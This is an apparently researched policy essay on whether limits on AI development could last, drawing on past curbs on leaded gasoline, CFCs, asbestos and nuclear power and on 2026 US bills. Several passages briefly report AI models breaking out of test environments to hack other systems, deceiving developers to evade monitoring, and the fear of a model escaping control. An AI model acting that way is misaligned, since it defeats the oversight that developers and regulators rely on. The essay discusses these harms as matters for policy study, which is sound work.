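| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Billions or trillions of dollars from having covid vaccines a month or more sooner | Medical ethics and review boards |

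Korzekwa concludes that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely when they block something useful.

Restricting the use of a technology slows its improvement, because a product's cost normally falls by a roughly constant fraction each time its total output doubles. Suppose a restricted product costs 100 and stops improving, while its substitute costs 130 and becomes 10 percent cheaper with each doubling. After three doublings, the substitute costs about 95. A restriction can therefore create the cheap substitute that later seems to explain why the restriction lasted.

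Korzekwa is most unsure about who could have captured the value. Vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing a month or two earlier, and most of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air. Korzekwa cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Germany's 2011 exit from nuclear power partly resolves this doubt, because four companies owned the reactors and expected to lose a lot of money. However, Jarvis estimates that the exit hardly reduced their nuclear profits.

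In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas takes a broader view, with examples including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, an early Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. People also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked, much as defenders of demand pull can decide, once a ban has lasted, that nobody wanted the technology.

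However, some of Maas's examples are open to that criticism. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to people seeing gasoline cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time stored little energy, which explains the decline at least as well. Many of the other examples are government or military projects with few paying customers, so they provide little evidence about commercial demand.

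The mechanized sawmill is a more relevant example. English investors avoided it for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it. Fear of a ban can evidently deter investment even when none exists, and investors in German reactors would have more reason to fear a ban because they have seen one extension canceled within months.

Maas finds that restraint by a single country or company was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Governments restricted leaded gasoline, CFCs, asbestos and nuclear power even though all four were earning money at the time and only nuclear power faced broad public hostility to the technology itself. They usually did so after companies had found another way to make money or could see one coming.

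## Whether these conditions could hold for AI

Unlike refiners and DuPont, which had other products to offer customers, OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their AI models. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's answers. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. How much a restriction would cost the companies depends on whether a government limits the training of more capable models, particular uses of existing models, or the chips and data centers that both require.

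### Training, uses and computing capacity

A limit on training would let customers keep the models they already have, just as Switzerland's ban on new reactors let existing ones keep running. But unlike the limits on lead, asbestos and CFCs, which applied to products that companies already sold, it would have to prevent an invention. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture therefore applies to it directly, because a single laboratory anywhere could obtain the capability it was meant to prevent.

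Limits on use are closer to the historical cases. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures are concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions. Most businesses that use AI in these ways do so openly, and a developer that loses one market keeps the others. But rules about what customers may do with a model cannot prevent accidents inside AI companies before the model goes on sale. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November 2026 that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

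Data centers are easier to inspect than software because they are large and use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train new models and run old ones, so a limit strict enough to slow training might also raise the price of AI for everyone who uses it. Some American towns are already trying to keep data centers out, and on November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, Political Wire reported that month. Opponents were mainly worried about utility bills, water and air pollution. A company that cannot build in one town can also look for another.

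### What is law and what is only proposed

In early December 2026, no US federal law limited how capable an AI model could be. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it would limit or require | Status |
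|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing inside companies; limits on release and on the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Bill in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill in the House |
| White House order of June 2026 | Early government access to some models | Voluntary |
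| White House accord of September 2026 | Outside auditors and internal controls | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | State law |

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball.

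The White House has relied on promises instead. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the six companies that signed the accord have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They did not agree on when the auditors must finish.

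The state AI laws come closest to passing the test that lead and asbestos rules passed, because members of Congress have tried to override them and have so far failed. But these laws mostly require companies to explain and report what they do, so their survival is little evidence about whether a limit that cost companies a lot of money would last.

### Measured injury and forecast risk

Many people who want to slow AI down fear a catastrophe that has not happened, such as a model escaping its developers' control and doing enormous damage. The harm so far is much smaller and includes a breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over that breach.

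Governments have acted on thinner evidence, as EPA did when it first limited lead in gasoline and Merkel's government did after Fukushima. Something similar may have begun with AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a sharp change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months before then. Testers can measure an ability like this before anyone uses it to do harm, so regulators can act on more than theory without waiting for victims.

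The argument against relying on forecasts is that they may not hold up in court. Judges rejected EPA's 1989 asbestos ban and its later rule on methylene chloride after finding the agency's analysis inadequate. A regulator that blocked a model would have to defend an estimate of damage from an event that had never happened. Much would depend on the legal test that Congress wrote. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Requiring the regulator to prove such a threat would resemble the demand for proof that defeated critics of leaded gasoline in 1925, while requiring only reasonable grounds for expecting one would be more like the Clean Air Act.

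Better records of accidents could make forecasts easier to defend, as blood tests did for lead. The state laws define a critical safety incident partly by the harm it causes. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm for an event to count as an incident, which would let regulators learn from near misses. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

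Lawsuits might also restrain AI companies, as they did asbestos companies. AI accidents can come to light quickly, and computer records may show which company's model was responsible. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most $10 billion. Liability alone would therefore give it far too little reason to be careful.

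### A limit that keeps rising

Most of the phased restrictions that held lowered the permitted amount to zero or nearly zero. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

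A limit on growth should be easier to accept than a phase-out because companies can keep selling and improving what they have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point when he called in September for a slowdown, writing that progress "will still seem fast".

But a limit on growth may become more expensive each year. Suppose a company would normally quadruple the computing power behind its largest model every year, but the government only lets it double it. After three years, the company could use 8 times as much as at the start instead of 64 times, and after five years, 32 times instead of 1,024. More computing power brings diminishing returns, so the lost value will grow more slowly than this gap, but it could still grow. By contrast, EPA expected the cost of its 1986 lead limit to fall over time.

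Capability is also harder to measure than lead. An inspector can check how many grams of lead a refinery has bought, but two good tests of capability may rank the same models differently. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers can get more out of the same chips with better methods. A regulator would probably need to limit both capability and computing power, and to revise the rules often, as members of the Montreal Protocol revise theirs.

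Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If computing power quadrupled each year, it would grow eightfold in that time. Refiners and chlorine companies used their extra time to install replacements, but AI companies could use it to build the more capable models that the law is supposed to slow. The delay could also give opponents a chance to reverse the law, as Belgium's long phase-out did. If the law passed in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, four months before a presidential election.

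### Who would be paid

Selling AI is a much bigger business than any that governments have compensated in the other cases. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited. That is more than ten times the total funding the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1990.

Revenue greatly overstates what a company would lose, however. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data center to train its next model, and a limit on training forces it to rent the chips to customers who run older models. If the rent is worth $8 billion, the company loses $2 billion plus whatever profit it expected from the new model. That profit is hard to estimate because nobody can know what the new model would have earned.

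Germany's Constitutional Court avoided this question by tying compensation to the 2002 quotas and to money already spent, not to everything the companies had hoped to earn. AI companies have no comparable quotas. American courts would apply their own law, but a government that wanted to limit compensation could act early and avoid promising companies that they may train any model they like.

Tradable rights would give companies a reason to defend the limit. Regulators could give each developer rights to a certain amount of computing power for training and let it sell any rights it didn't use. A company with spare rights would lose money if the limit ended, as refiners with spare lead rights would have. The largest developers would probably receive the most rights, and smaller competitors could complain that the government had protected the leaders from them.

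Congress can also compensate companies with relief from state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden many of these laws, which Bullock thinks would make an otherwise good framework harmful. The three newer bills let states impose stricter rules, so they give companies less in return for obeying federal rules.

### Whether narrower systems could replace general ones

Many customers want a system for a particular job and do not care whether it can do anything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write software or run a business. If systems like it could provide most of the benefit, society would lose little by limiting general ones. Customers could also keep using existing models instead of more advanced ones, or employ people to do the work. A firm that cannot buy a better AI accountant can go on employing a human one, so it loses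 the difference in cost and quality between the two, which may be much less than the accountant's salary.

This argument is weaker for jobs that neither people nor narrow systems can do. Much of the hope for advanced AI is that it will make discoveries that would otherwise take decades. A general system is also valuable because its owner does not have to know in advance what it will be used for. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's claim that attempts at prevention fail would therefore apply to an AI that could do most research.

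Limiting AI could cost far more than the earlier restrictions did. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would add one percentage point to annual economic growth, and a limit cut that to half a point. After ten years the economy would be about 5 percent smaller than without the limit. Germany's nuclear exit costs at most about 0.3 percent of national income a year. If AI added only a tenth as much growth and the limit still halved it, the loss would be about 0.5 percent, much closer to the German figure.

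Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, acknowledges that simple economic models predict enormous gains from powerful AI. But he argues that officials know only that someone is promising these gains, and they have heard similar promises about other technologies. In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20 percent. Uncertainty about the gains makes a limit easier to pass, but it shrinks as AI models improve, so this advantage could disappear when the limit starts to matter.

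### AI leaders who ask for limits

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). By September 16, the Associated Press was reporting disagreement elsewhere in the industry (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026, published by ABC News).

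The leading AI companies may have commercial reasons to support a limit, as well as fears about safety. Each spends heavily on chips because the others do, and all of them could save money by slowing down together. A limit might also protect them from competitors that are behind. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Under such an agreement, subscribers would pay for models that improved more slowly.

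Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to want Congress to require it. Competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to improve their products more slowly, but they can safely obey a limit that Congress has imposed. DuPont likewise needed governments to create the market for its substitutes.

The companies' support is weaker on the details. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after other safety advocates criticized it too. Oil companies were similarly vague about limits on methane.

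Large refiners defended the lead limits after paying to comply with them, which is the best historical case for taking the split seriously. AI companies that pay for auditors and safety controls could likewise come to resent competitors that do not. But auditing costs very little compared with giving up a better model, so companies might support mandatory audits and still oppose a limit on training. Chip makers have even less reason to support a training limit because, like the makers of lead additives, they earn more when customers use more of their product.

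### Why a limit on AI is easy to reverse

Germany's nuclear exit became harder to reverse as crews dismantled the reactors, but deleting an AI model's weights doesn't create the same barrier if someone else has a copy. Many companies also publish their weights, which no law can reliably recall. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could work for a model that runs only in the company's data centers, but not for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

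A limit on training would leave the chips and the engineers in place, so a company could start a larger training run soon after the limit ended. Germany's 2002 nuclear exit had the same weakness because it left most of the reactors running.

A restriction could become harder to reverse if it lasted long enough to change where people invest. Heninger expects money and talent to move to other industries during a long pause, which would slow the invention of better training methods. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas suggests redirecting investment in AI hardware, and notes that an earlier choice of hardware may have delayed neural networks, the approach behind today's models, by decades. Advanced chips also become outdated within years, while reactors can run for half a century. If companies stopped making the most powerful chips, the ability to train large models would gradually shrink even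 if no one destroyed the existing ones.

For now, most of the irreversible steps are making AI harder to restrict. Companies are building data centers, workers are learning to depend on models, and published weights spread further every month. The longer a government waits, the more people will stand to lose from a restriction.

### Chips, open models and rival countries

Heninger points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips. A few governments could therefore control supply, and they could copy the Montreal Protocol by banning chip sales to countries outside an agreement. The protocol's trade rules helped bring countries into the treaty even though CFCs were much easier to make than advanced chips.

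Chip smuggling is already a concern. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it. Monitors would also have more trouble detecting illegal training than illegal CFC-11, which left traces in the air. They could find a large data center by its power use, but would need access to its records or equipment to tell whether it was training a model or running one.

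Models can also cross borders more easily than chips. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best model with downloadable weights on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If only American developers stopped and their Chinese competitors kept their present pace, the American lead would be gone by spring. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

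Chinese developers might not keep that pace. Heninger argues that copying a technology is much easier than inventing one, and that innovation seldom moves to another country when regulation suppresses it at home. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines sooner than Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective. This argument is hard to apply to AI because a three-month gap does not show whether Chinese developers are following American discoveries or making their own. If they depend on American discoveries, a limit in the United States would slow both countries.

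The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. China has separately proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in October that the draft would not cover access through websites or apps and would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Such controls could keep some Chinese technology in China, but they would not limit what Chinese companies develop.

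### Whether the precedents apply

Heninger makes the boldest case that ordinary regulation could stop AI for a long time. American companies began no new reactors between 1978 and 2013, although nuclear power was supposed to be the technology of the future. Regulators added requirements until building a plant no longer made economic sense. They did not need to abolish nuclear power or monitor everyone in the country, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

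Several writers think a lasting ban on AI would need much more force. Heninger quotes Barnett, who predicted that an indefinite pause would require "a worldwide police state", and Nora Belrose, who feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. They argue that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Scott Alexander objected instead that a future without AI might be worse than the risk of building it, which is a reason not to want a ban rather than a reason to expect one to fail.

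Part of the disagreement is about time. According to Heninger, Barnett accepted that existing institutions might manage a pause of 50 years but not one of 1,000. Neither the lead limits nor the Montreal Protocol has existed for 50 years yet. Heninger concedes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, but argues, regarding longer ones, that even a police state cannot last if each new generation stops believing in it.

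Maas, writing in 2022, was more cautious and thought that the features that had helped earlier restraint, including public dislike of the technology, were weak or missing for AI. Public opinion may be changing. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. A poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. Public opposition helped end nuclear power in Germany, but that followed decades of protest, and people who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast may not be willing to give it up.

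Military rivalry is the hardest part of the argument for restraint. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that countries do not necessarily gain by racing, because a country that builds an AI it cannot control gains nothing. Suppose a government values winning safely at 100 and losing control at −1,000. If its rival has stopped, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of losing control is below about 9 percent. If its rival is still racing, a government that stops alone gives up its chance of winning, and much of the danger remains. Two governments that both believe the risk is high would therefore prefer to stop together, but each needs a way to check that the other has stopped. The Soviet Union, for example, kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

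No case in this report shows a limit holding for decades when the technology had no good substitute and rival countries stood to gain by breaking the limit. Supporters of restraint need such a case. Germany gave up cheap electricity when it abandoned nuclear power, but it could replace that electricity, and no rival gained much from its decision. The Montreal Protocol included rival countries, but its members could buy adequate substitutes for CFCs.

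Sceptics need a case in which the leading countries seriously tried to enforce a limit and failed because the technology was too valuable. American encryption controls come close to such a case for AI models that already exist, but they were meant to stop the spread of an existing technology, not to prevent its invention. Belgium may be a better warning for models that people already use, because it abandoned its plan to phase out nuclear power while it still depended heavily on its reactors.
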